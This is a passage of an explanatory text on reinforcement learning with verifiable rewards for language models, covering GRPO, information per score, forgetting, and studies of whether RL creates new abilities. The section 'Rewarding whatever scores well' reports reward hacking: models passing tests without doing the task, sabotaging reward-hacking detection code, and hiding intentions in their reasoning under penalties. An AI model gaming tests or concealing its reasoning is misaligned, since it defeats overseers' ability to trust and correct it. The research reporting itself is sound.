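For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one. Rewards of this kind are called verifiable rewards, and *DeepSeek-R1* made them famous. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped training on demonstrations because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek left out problems that ask for a proof because proofs are hard to check automatically.

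Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, the share of correct responses rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses became much longer, and the model reviewed its work and tried other approaches more often, although no reward depended on doing so.

On a question with the starting success rate of 15.6%, 93% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one correct answer. DeepSeek attributes this to pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code, which let the model generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

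DeepSeek didn't use PPO's extra network for the baseline. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. This is especially hard when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. DeepSeek used the other responses to the same question instead, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If *G* responses earn rewards *r*₁ to *r*_*G*, the advantage of response *i* is

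*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where both statistics come from the same group, so the group's mean serves as the baseline.

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage in absolute value. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If six are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

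Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the small updates that rare successes produce. At a success rate of 1%, the average update from plain scores is 1% as large as the update from being told the answer. The division raises this to about 10% with very large groups, but only to about 2.6% with groups of eight, because most groups of that size contain no success and so produce no update to enlarge.

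In a test on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage therefore seems to be that it needs less memory and tuning.

### Groups with nothing to compare

If all the responses in a group are wrong, they all score 0, and so the mean is 0 too. Every *A*ᵢ is then 0, so the updates sum to 0 and the prompt has no effect on training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The prompt also has no effect when all the responses are correct. (In practice, a tiny constant added to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero.)

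If each response is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a group is

*p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 without a signal | Groups of 16 without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

More is lost when every response in a group is wrong than when every response is correct, because a model that gets everything right has little left to learn from that prompt. A bandit learner with upper confidence bounds would at least become less likely to repeat the actions that had failed. Under GRPO the failures change nothing, so the model will sample from the same probabilities next time, apart from whatever it has learned from other prompts. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, likewise conclude that the model has to produce successful attempts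 itself for this kind of training to work.

As training in *DAPO* progressed, more prompts had only correct responses, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to learning. The team therefore kept drawing prompts until the batch contained 512 with both right and wrong responses. This was the last of five changes the team added one after another to plain GRPO, which scored 30% on AIME 2024. The first four raised the score to 42%, and this one raised it to 50%. It was the largest single gain, although the order of the changes may have affected its size.

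*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the prompts this method discards are mostly the hardest and the easiest. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 50% and half a rate of 1%. With groups of 16, the method keeps nearly all the easier prompts but only 15% of the harder ones, so the harder half makes up 13% of the final batch. *Reinforce-Ada* proposes giving hard prompts more samples. At a success rate of 1%, a prompt needs 69 responses for an even chance of at least one success, and 299 for a 95% chance.

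Researchers were still working on the problem in August 2026, when *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposed amplifying the advantages of responses to hard prompts. This can strengthen the effect of a rare success, but it has no effect when the advantage is zero. For problems that a model fails to solve in 256 attempts, Cai and colleagues use a few worked solutions from a teacher.

### Bits per attempt

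We can measure the difference between a grade and an answer in bits. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *bits per sample* used this measure to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers, so a guess is right with probability *p* = 0.01. Learning the correct answer provides −log₂ *p* = 6.6 bits. Learning only whether the guess was right provides, on average,

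−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) = 0.08 bits.

The guess is right in one case out of 100, and the learner then gains the full 6.6 bits. In the other 99 cases it gains 0.014 bits, because it has ruled out only one of the 100 answers. A right-or-wrong score provides at most 1 bit on average, which it reaches only when *p* is 50%.

Patel's comparison wrongly makes scores look more informative than answers when *p* is above 50%, because it counts only the case in which the likely answer is correct. A score can't provide more information than the answer, since a learner that knows the answer also knows whether its guess was right. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, learning which is correct provides 1.49 bits on average. Learning only whether a guess drawn from the same probabilities was right provides an average of 0.91 bits.

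This doesn't affect the main point about low success rates. Patel argues that a model spends most of its training at such rates, because going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much computation as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This extrapolation is rough because the scaling laws behind it describe how well models predict text, not how often they solve problems. If it is right, scores are useful only late in training, and developers should choose problems that the model solves about half the time. Patel thinks this also helps explain why programs learn games so well by playing against themselves, since an equally good opponent keeps the success rate near 50%.

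The gap widens as responses get longer. A worked solution of 5,000 tokens provides some information with every token, while a score for a response of that length still provides at most 1 bit. If scores provide so little information, a model shouldn't need to change much to store it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, also from 2025, tested this prediction.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a model without changing its original weights. It replaces each weight matrix *W* with *W* + γ*BA* and trains only *B* and *A*, which are much smaller. At rank 1, the smallest possible, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, this leaves about 3 million parameters to train.

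Thinking Machines trained the model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, that is at most 320,000 bits, which the 3 million numbers should easily have been able to store. Rank-1 training matched the performance of training all the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank training also kept up on small and medium-sized collections of examples, but it fell behind on large ones once there was too much to store. Matching full training therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback came as scores. The mathematics experiment shows that a very small change to the weights is enough for learning from scores, but it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

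By the same count, the scores on DeepSeek's 5.3 million responses provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that ordinary training text contains about 3 bits of information per token. At that rate, the scores contained no more information than 1.8 million tokens of text, while the base model was trained on 14.8 trillion.

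Scores work surprisingly well given how little information they carry. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that reinforcement learning can bring clear gains in as few as ten steps. With batches as large as DeepSeek's, ten steps provide at most 5,120 bits. The essay offers what it calls a speculative explanation, that these few bits all concern success at the task. Most of the bits in a text concern other things, such as which of two synonyms the writer picked. Patel makes a similar point and adds that pretraining texts often lack the reasoning by which someone noticed and corrected a mistake.

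The 2026 essay also explains why the few bits are enough only for a strong base model. Scores can make small, precise changes to a model, but could never teach it English. According to the essay, language models have hardly had to explore so far because pretraining already covers such a wide range of behaviour. When a model can't yet do a task at all, developers add a stage of training on similar material until it sometimes succeeds.

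The essay reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses works less well than policy gradients, and attributes this to the irrelevant information in each token. This is one of its weaker arguments, because with rewards of 1 and 0, no baseline and fresh samples, a policy gradient step is the same as a fine-tuning step on the successes. If policy gradients do better in practice, the reason is more likely that they also learn from failures or use fresher samples.

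### Rewarding whatever scores well

Policy gradients strengthen any sampled response that scores well, whether or not it does the task. Suppose a model solves a programming task properly in 1% of its attempts, and in another 2% it writes code that passes the tests without doing what the task requires, which researchers call reward hacking. Both kinds of attempt score 1. At first the second kind receives twice the total weight, and its lead then grows.

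When a model learns from scores, the developer chooses only the test, and the model's own sampling determines which ways of passing it the model tries. Exploration therefore makes the model more likely to find hacks as well as good solutions. A demonstration can also contain a bad method, but only if somebody chose to include it.

Milder versions of the same problem are common. DeepSeek's first reasoning model mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning because the reward depended on the answer and format, not the language. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Patel suspects that right-or-wrong scores also reinforce shortcuts, such as matching a problem to a familiar type. A careful general approach would earn the same score, but the model samples it much less often.

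Reward models are easier to exploit than fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training against a reward model for human preferences can lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which stronger selection by an imperfect score first raises and then lowers the true quality of the chosen responses.

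More detailed scores can give a model new ways to exploit them. The same survey describes work by Cheng and colleagues on rewards for individual reasoning steps. If a response's value is the sum of its step scores, a model can raise it by adding harmless filler. For example, a good step that scores 0.9 and a faulty one that scores 0.2 add up to 1.1, and three filler steps at 0.8 each bring the total to 3.5. If the value is the lowest step score, the filler leaves it at 0.2. Cheng and colleagues found that using the minimum greatly reduced this kind of reward hacking.

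In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the effects can spread well beyond the task. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

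In a variant of the experiment, the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but it showed far less of the other bad behaviour. This suggests that what training reinforces depends on both the response and how the model interprets it. The researchers had supplied the hacks, so the study is better evidence of what happens once a model starts sampling them than of how often a model would discover them unaided. More generally, a model influences its own training if it influences which responses it samples.

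Penalising bad intentions in a model's written reasoning is an unsafe remedy. The survey describes experiments by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties led models to hide their intentions behind harmless-looking reasoning.

### What the model forgets

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already has. Ouyang and colleagues saw this in 2022, when their model scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, even with the drift penalty. They greatly reduced the damage by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text, which provides instructive feedback.

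Even so, learning from scores seems to cause less forgetting than learning from examples. Idan Shenfield, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared the two in 2025 on language tasks and robot control. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities. With either method, the amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's probabilities on the new task had moved from their original values.

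Sampling from the model keeps this distance short. For example, suppose a question has two correct responses, A and B, to which the model gives probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. Policy gradients mostly strengthen A, because the model samples it 100 times as often. A teacher who prefers B will train the model to produce B. Both models then answer correctly, but by the measure in the drift penalty, log(π/π₀), the model trained with policy gradients has moved by about log 10 = 2.3 and the one trained by the teacher by about log 1,000 = 6.9.

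Shenfield and colleagues tested this explanation on a small artificial task, where they could work out which correct answers would change the model least. When they trained the model on those answers as ordinary examples, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So training on scores preserves old abilities because it leads the model to correct answers close to its own, and a teacher who could choose such answers would do at least as well.

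## Whether scoring can take a model beyond what it could already produce, 2025 to 2026

Policy gradients strengthen responses that the model has sampled, so they may not be able to teach a model to solve problems it could not already solve. Researchers tested this in many experiments in 2025 and 2026 and reached opposite conclusions. They disagree partly about what it means to say that a model "could not" solve a problem.

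### The chance of at least one success

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a single attempt will almost always suggest that it can't solve the problem. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. With a success rate of *p* and independent attempts,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@128 of 72% and a pass@1,024 of more than 99.99%. When *k* is large, pass@*k* depends less on how often the model succeeds and more on whether it ever succeeds.

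To estimate pass@k, researchers draw *n* responses, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* responses would contain a correct one:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 of 10 responses are correct and *k* is 5, there are 252 possible groups, of which 56 contain no correct response, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Putting the observed 20% straight into the first formula would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

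A run of failures never proves that a model can't solve a problem. It only limits how high the success rate is likely to be. The table gives the success rate at which a model would still fail every time in 5% of such runs:

| Failures in a row | Success rate that would still be plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on problem sets ranging from school arithmetic to competitions. They made similar comparisons for programming and for problems with pictures.

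The trained models did better on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts, *k*, grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, some trained models led their base models by nearly 30 points on a single attempt but fell behind at larger *k*.

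An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but average pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%, because the trained model almost never solves problem B. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their data, where training increased both the number of problems the model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved.

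With enough attempts, a model can also get answers right by luck. The answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand for the hardest questions each model had solved, those it got right less than 5% of the time. On the school arithmetic set, each model had solved 25 such questions. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had correct reasoning on five of the six questions the researchers could judge, and the trained model on four of six. The samples are small, but they show no sign that the base models were ahead because of guessing. The curves also crossed in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

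They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning would have been unusual for the base model. For two AIME problems, they calculated the probability that the base model assigned to 16 responses from each model. The trained model's responses were of the kind that the base model was most likely to write. Two problems are weak evidence for a general claim, but on AIME as a whole, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

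Changing the training method made little difference. In one set of experiments, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and in every case the trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. A weak penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, although we might expect such a penalty to protect rare solutions.

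By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, which are instructive feedback, beat its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods of training on scores make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which solutions it can find.

### Zero probability and small probability

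Scores can't strengthen a response whose probability is exactly zero, but the softmax formula gives every possible text a probability above zero. That includes a correct proof of any provable theorem, as long as the proof fits within the length limit. In this sense the base model can already produce every possible text, so the claim that training can't go beyond it is trivially true.

(The sampling software can create true zeros. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that discards the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. A response that needs one of those tokens will never appear in such a test, however large *k* is. This applied to both the base and the trained models.)

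Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, count a correct solution as within a model's reach if its probability is above a small threshold ε, rather than merely above zero. They chose ε so that such a solution would probably appear in a realistic number of samples. They then drew up to 8,192 responses per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some puzzles, and sorted the solutions by which model found them.

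The trained model of most interest was ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had gone through unusually long reinforcement learning. It and its base model had 2,388 solutions in common. The trained model found 48 others and missed 175 that the base model found. Training lost about 7% of the base model's solutions, and only 2% of the trained model's solutions were new. On AIME 2024, the base model's pass@8,192 was 93.3%, against 83.3% for an earlier version of the trained model, a difference of three problems out of 30.

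Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance. A solution with a probability of 1 in 8,192 turns up in only 63% of runs of 8,192 samples, so even two identical models would seem to differ a little. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in all the models they tested, although the two were close in some of the larger ones. Phi4-Reason-Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model, gained 16 solutions and lost 23.

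A solution can be likely enough to appear in such a test but too unlikely to appear in training. If training draws 16 responses to a problem on each of ten occasions, a solution with a probability of 1 in 8,192 has about a 2% chance of appearing. Training will probably never reward that solution, even though the base model can "reach" it at pass@8,192.

### Starting from no successes

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies trained models too briefly and relied too heavily on mathematics and programming, where base models are already well trained and may have little left to discover. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. To keep it exploring, they took several measures, such as periodically replacing the reference model in the drift penalty. They reported that the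 trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed even with very many samples.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, partly confirmed this. Most of the 48 new solutions came from outside mathematics, and the trained model clearly gained solutions on a few types of puzzle, including Boxnet and one about dice. On other types, such as counting legs and working out family relationships, it lost solutions. Prolonged training can therefore teach a model some new tasks and still leave it able to solve fewer problems overall.

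A mixed collection of tasks makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single, newly invented type of problem. It adapts Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before. In the problems it studies most closely, the program has to accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colours and reject all others.

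Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test problems at pass@128. If that means 12,800 failed attempts, its average success rate was probably below 0.025%. Ordinary GRPO training with a reward of 1 for a fully correct program made no progress, because GRPO relies on differences in reward within a group of responses, and there are none when every response scores 0.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of its tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped. Very few of its programs were fully correct, but some were, so the researchers switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all of the test problems.

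We should expect roughly this long wait and sudden rise from policy gradients. Each step used 48 problems with 16 responses each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is less than one correct program per step on average. Every success makes the next one more likely, so improvement is very slow at first and then accelerates. Partial credit mattered because it rewarded programs that were partly correct, which brought the first full successes within reach.

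This is strong evidence that scores alone can teach a model to solve a type of problem on which it had practically no chance before. But the method needs partial credit that leads in the right direction. Tests make this easy to provide for programs, but a half-finished mathematical argument is much harder to grade automatically. Sun and colleagues also found limits when they trained models on a related task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of skills that the model had practised separately, but rarely to problems that required a different kind of solution.

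### Putting known skills together

Most new solutions consist of familiar steps in a new arrangement. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora studied such arrangements with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to make a target. For example, 20, 5 and 3 can make 7 as 20 ÷ 5 + 3, which has the pattern *A* ÷ *B* + *C*. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers and checked which patterns the models had learned.

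The models also got better at larger puzzles. With 32 attempts, they solved between 68% and 75% of five-number puzzles and between 41% and 45% of six-number puzzles. Park and colleagues then removed the pattern *A* ÷ *B* + *C* and every four-number pattern built on it from the training puzzles. The smallest model still learned to use *A* ÷ *B* + *C*, and then the four-number patterns.

The base model could already write expressions with these patterns, but it hardly ever wrote them for the puzzles they solved, even with 512 times the training budget. Whether training taught it a new skill here depends on how "new skill" is defined, but the ability to tell when to use these expressions was new for practical purposes.

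Some arrangements remained hard. To write 6 ÷ (3 − 5 ÷ 2) = 12, a model has to write "6 ÷" before it has worked out the divisor. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used patterns that divide one number by an expression of the other three, compared with 88% for patterns that divide one pair of numbers by another. Park and colleagues found the same order of difficulty in five-number puzzles, so the length of a solution matters less than its structure.

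Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked which skills a model needs before it can learn from scores to combine them. They wrote biographies of fictional people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer questions about them. Some facts were in the model's weights from training, and others appeared only in the prompt. The hardest questions required both. For example, the prompt might name a newspaper's new editor, and the model would have to supply the name of that editor's business partner from its weights.

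In this study, supervised fine-tuning on the combined questions mostly taught the model to repeat familiar patterns. It got 90% right when the questions followed patterns from training, but only 18% when they involved types of relationship that no training question had used. Fine-tuning on the two skills separately, followed by reinforcement learning on the combined questions, worked much better on unfamiliar relationships. Reinforcement learning did not produce this improvement if the model had learned only one of the skills or neither.

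Cheng and colleagues describe training on scores as synthesising a new skill from its parts. However, the model that had learned the two skills separately already answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly before any reinforcement learning. At those rates, most groups of eight responses would contain a success to learn from.

### Gains at the edge of competence

Nobody can be sure what text commercial or openly released models were pretrained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models of 100 million parameters from scratch. They generated arithmetic word problems, controlling how many operations each one needed, and pretrained the models on those with 2 to 10. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky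 guesses.

They then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, whichever training problems they used. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model solved those training problems sometimes but not reliably. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved, worked much less well.

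Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence" and argue that it reconciles the earlier studies. Yue and colleagues had tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found new abilities had used unfamiliar puzzles. This account seems largely right, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pass@128 on the familiar problems was already close to 100%, so no training method could have raised it much. A ceiling can't explain Yue and colleagues' finding that a trained model's pass@k at large *k* often falls below the base model's.

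The pretraining mixture also mattered. When stories of a certain kind made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's arithmetic to them. At 1%, the transfer succeeded even on the longest problems, although the stories of that kind in pretraining were all of the simplest type.

Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing problems that a model fails on the first attempt but solves within *k* attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. Problems that were too hard at the start would later become solvable. If this works over many rounds, the final model could solve problems that the original would not have solved in any practical number of attempts, even though each round rewarded only solutions that the current model could find.

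### New strategies or better use of old ones

Two studies from the summer of 2026 looked more closely at the strategies models use. Both trained models on controlled tasks using GRPO and rewards for the final answer, but they reached different conclusions.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems with 11 made-up symbols in place of numbers. In half of the problems, the model was given a starting value and a list of operations and had to find the result. In the other half, it was given the result and had to find the starting value. A solver can work through the operations forwards, which suits the first kind of problem, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

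The researchers first used examples to teach some models only one strategy and others both. They then trained all of them by reinforcement learning on longer problems. On these longer problems, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Strategies taught by example | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Both | 47% | 96% |

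The models that knew both strategies had been choosing between them at random. Within about 40 training steps, they learned to match the strategy to the problem. The models that knew only one strategy never developed the other, though they could still get better at the one they had. The backwards-only models went from 39% to 96% on the problems that suited that strategy, but only when the training problems were harder than the examples.

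Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems in several parts, where the answer to one part feeds into the next. Models that had seen two-part examples learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Those that had seen only single problems made no progress on chains, although they had the skills for each part. The researchers saw no new strategies emerge and concluded that scores select and improve existing ones. They note that this conflicts with work by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned separately.

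A month later, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reported new strategies in a small model that learned to simplify strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can simplify "bae" to "bc", and then "bc" to "a". Pretraining contained only single steps like these. Solving the harder problems in single steps would have exceeded the 256-token limit, so the model could succeed only by taking shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a".

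The base model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. Because the rules were known, the researchers could check every step. The model first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 rounds of training, it began to use valid shortcuts more often, and by about 12,500 rounds it used them more than single steps. It also reused shortcuts it had found earlier, so its use of them wasn't just luck.

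Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning the model on its own successful responses. Fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but soon stopped helping, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. This happens because a successful response can contain a bad step, which fine-tuning copies too. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose two of eight responses succeed, and a certain invalid step appears in one of the successes and five of the failures. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the advantages for that step sum to 1.73 − 5 × 0.58 = −1.2, and the step becomes less likely. The comparison supports the view that policy gradients do better than copying successes because they also use the failures.

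The shortcuts also depended on pretraining, developing only if the model had seen simplifying steps in long chains. When pretraining included about as many of these steps but more scattered, the model rarely found the shortcuts.

They repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B on circuits made of logic gates. Examples taught the model to remove one gate at a time, which was again too slow for the harder problems. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them even with 1,024 attempts. Every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut. The researchers also looked for a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, and the model used it on seven of the nine circuits they checked.

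The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained for 500 to 1,000 steps, whereas the shortcuts in the string task took thousands of rounds to become common. Steps and rounds aren't directly comparable, but a shorter run of the string experiment would probably have found no new strategies either. The string task also included many easy problems, so the model had some successes from the start. A model that has never seen a chain of problems may fail every attempt at one and get no signal. This would also explain why Cheng and colleagues' model could learn to combine skills without examples, since it already succeeded about a quarter of the time.

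They may also disagree about what "new" means. A shortcut from "bae" to "a" does nothing that the two single steps can't do, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues might count it as an improvement to an existing strategy. But no step of this kind appeared in pretraining, and it made the difference between never solving a problem and solving it regularly.

### What twenty released models gained

Experiments on invented tasks show what scoring can achieve, but not its usual effect. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared each of 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the model it was trained from, using physics and mathematics problems. The starting models already reasoned at length, and developers had trained them further with rewards for the final answer.

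Every such test limits the number of tokens in a response, and a response that runs out of tokens scores 0. A model can therefore improve its score just by finishing sooner. Suppose the base model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 44%. Yang's method attributes 0.2 × 0.55 = 11 points of the gain to finishing more responses and 0.6 × 0.05 = 3 points to reliability, the share of finished responses that are right.

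Yang then separates out a third part, called reach, for problems that only the trained model can solve. A problem counts towards reach only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Eight failures are weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang therefore subtracts the problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model got wrong in all eight attempts. If the two models were equally good, these chance results would cancel out on average.

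With tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores, but the base models made up most of this difference when given more tokens. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained with limits that their base models rarely hit. At those limits, finishing added an average of only 0.2 points on physics, and reliability added 3.2. Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four problem sets, and averaged 0.3 on the main physics set.

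Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model seemed to have solved, and confirmed this for only five. In most of the other cases, the base model solved the problem given more attempts. In some, the two models' answers differed only in form, and the automatic checker had accepted only the trained model's. On problems that the base model solved sometimes and the trained model solved more often, the decisive step in the trained model's solution nearly always appeared somewhere in the base model's attempts. The base model had often written that step even in its wrong attempts but failed to complete the solution correctly.

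These results fit Yue and colleagues' account well, but the definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never got right if it ran out of tokens on some attempts. A later success on one of these counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems made up about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third where the token limit was tight. If Yang had counted them as unsolved, reach would have risen above 2 points for only one model in this check, the second version of ProRL, at 6.7. That model also accounts for two of the five physics problems that held up. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiments would mostly count as finishing under the same definition, because the base model failed by running out of tokens.

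Another limit is that the starting models had mostly learned from the worked solutions of stronger models, so they may have had less to discover than models fresh from pretraining. Yang also filtered the main physics set to problems that one base model could sometimes solve, which makes reach look smaller. However, a harder set without this filter gave at most 1.8 points. Language models read most of the solutions, and a human checked only a sample.

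Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. They tested the base and trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, using the same 24 methods of sampling and search for both. With up to four attempts, the trained version did better with every method. The base model matched or beat it with two methods at eight attempts, and with 13 methods at 16 attempts. On this kind of problem, then, training helped about as much as a few extra attempts.

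### The computational price of rare solutions

If the base model rarely produces good responses, a cleverer learning algorithm might still find them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how much such an algorithm can help. They distinguish the number of responses the learner must have scored from the number it must sample from the model.

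Their measure of coverage compares the base model, π₀, with the best policy, π\*, which maximises reward minus the usual penalty for drifting. The coverage coefficient is

*C* = max π\*(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*),

where the maximum is over all prompts *x* and responses *y*. A large value of *C* means poor coverage. Suppose the base model gives the only good response a probability of one in a million, that response scores 1 and everything else 0, and the penalty has a strength of β = 0.05. The best policy then produces the good response 99.8% of the time, so *C* is about a million.

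A learner that explores deliberately doesn't need a million scores. Foster and colleagues assume that each response is described by *d* known features and that its reward is a weighted sum of them. The score of one response then helps predict the scores of others with similar features. With a bonus for uncertainty, a learner can get within ε of the best policy using a number of scores proportional to *d*²/ε², whatever the coverage. For ten features and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 scores, leaving out constants and logarithms. Without deliberate exploration, the number of scores needed can grow in proportion to *C*.

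The number of samples is another matter. Foster and colleagues prove that for any learner that gets its responses by sampling from the model, there are problems on which the number of samples must be at least of order

min{*C*, exp(*R*/β)},

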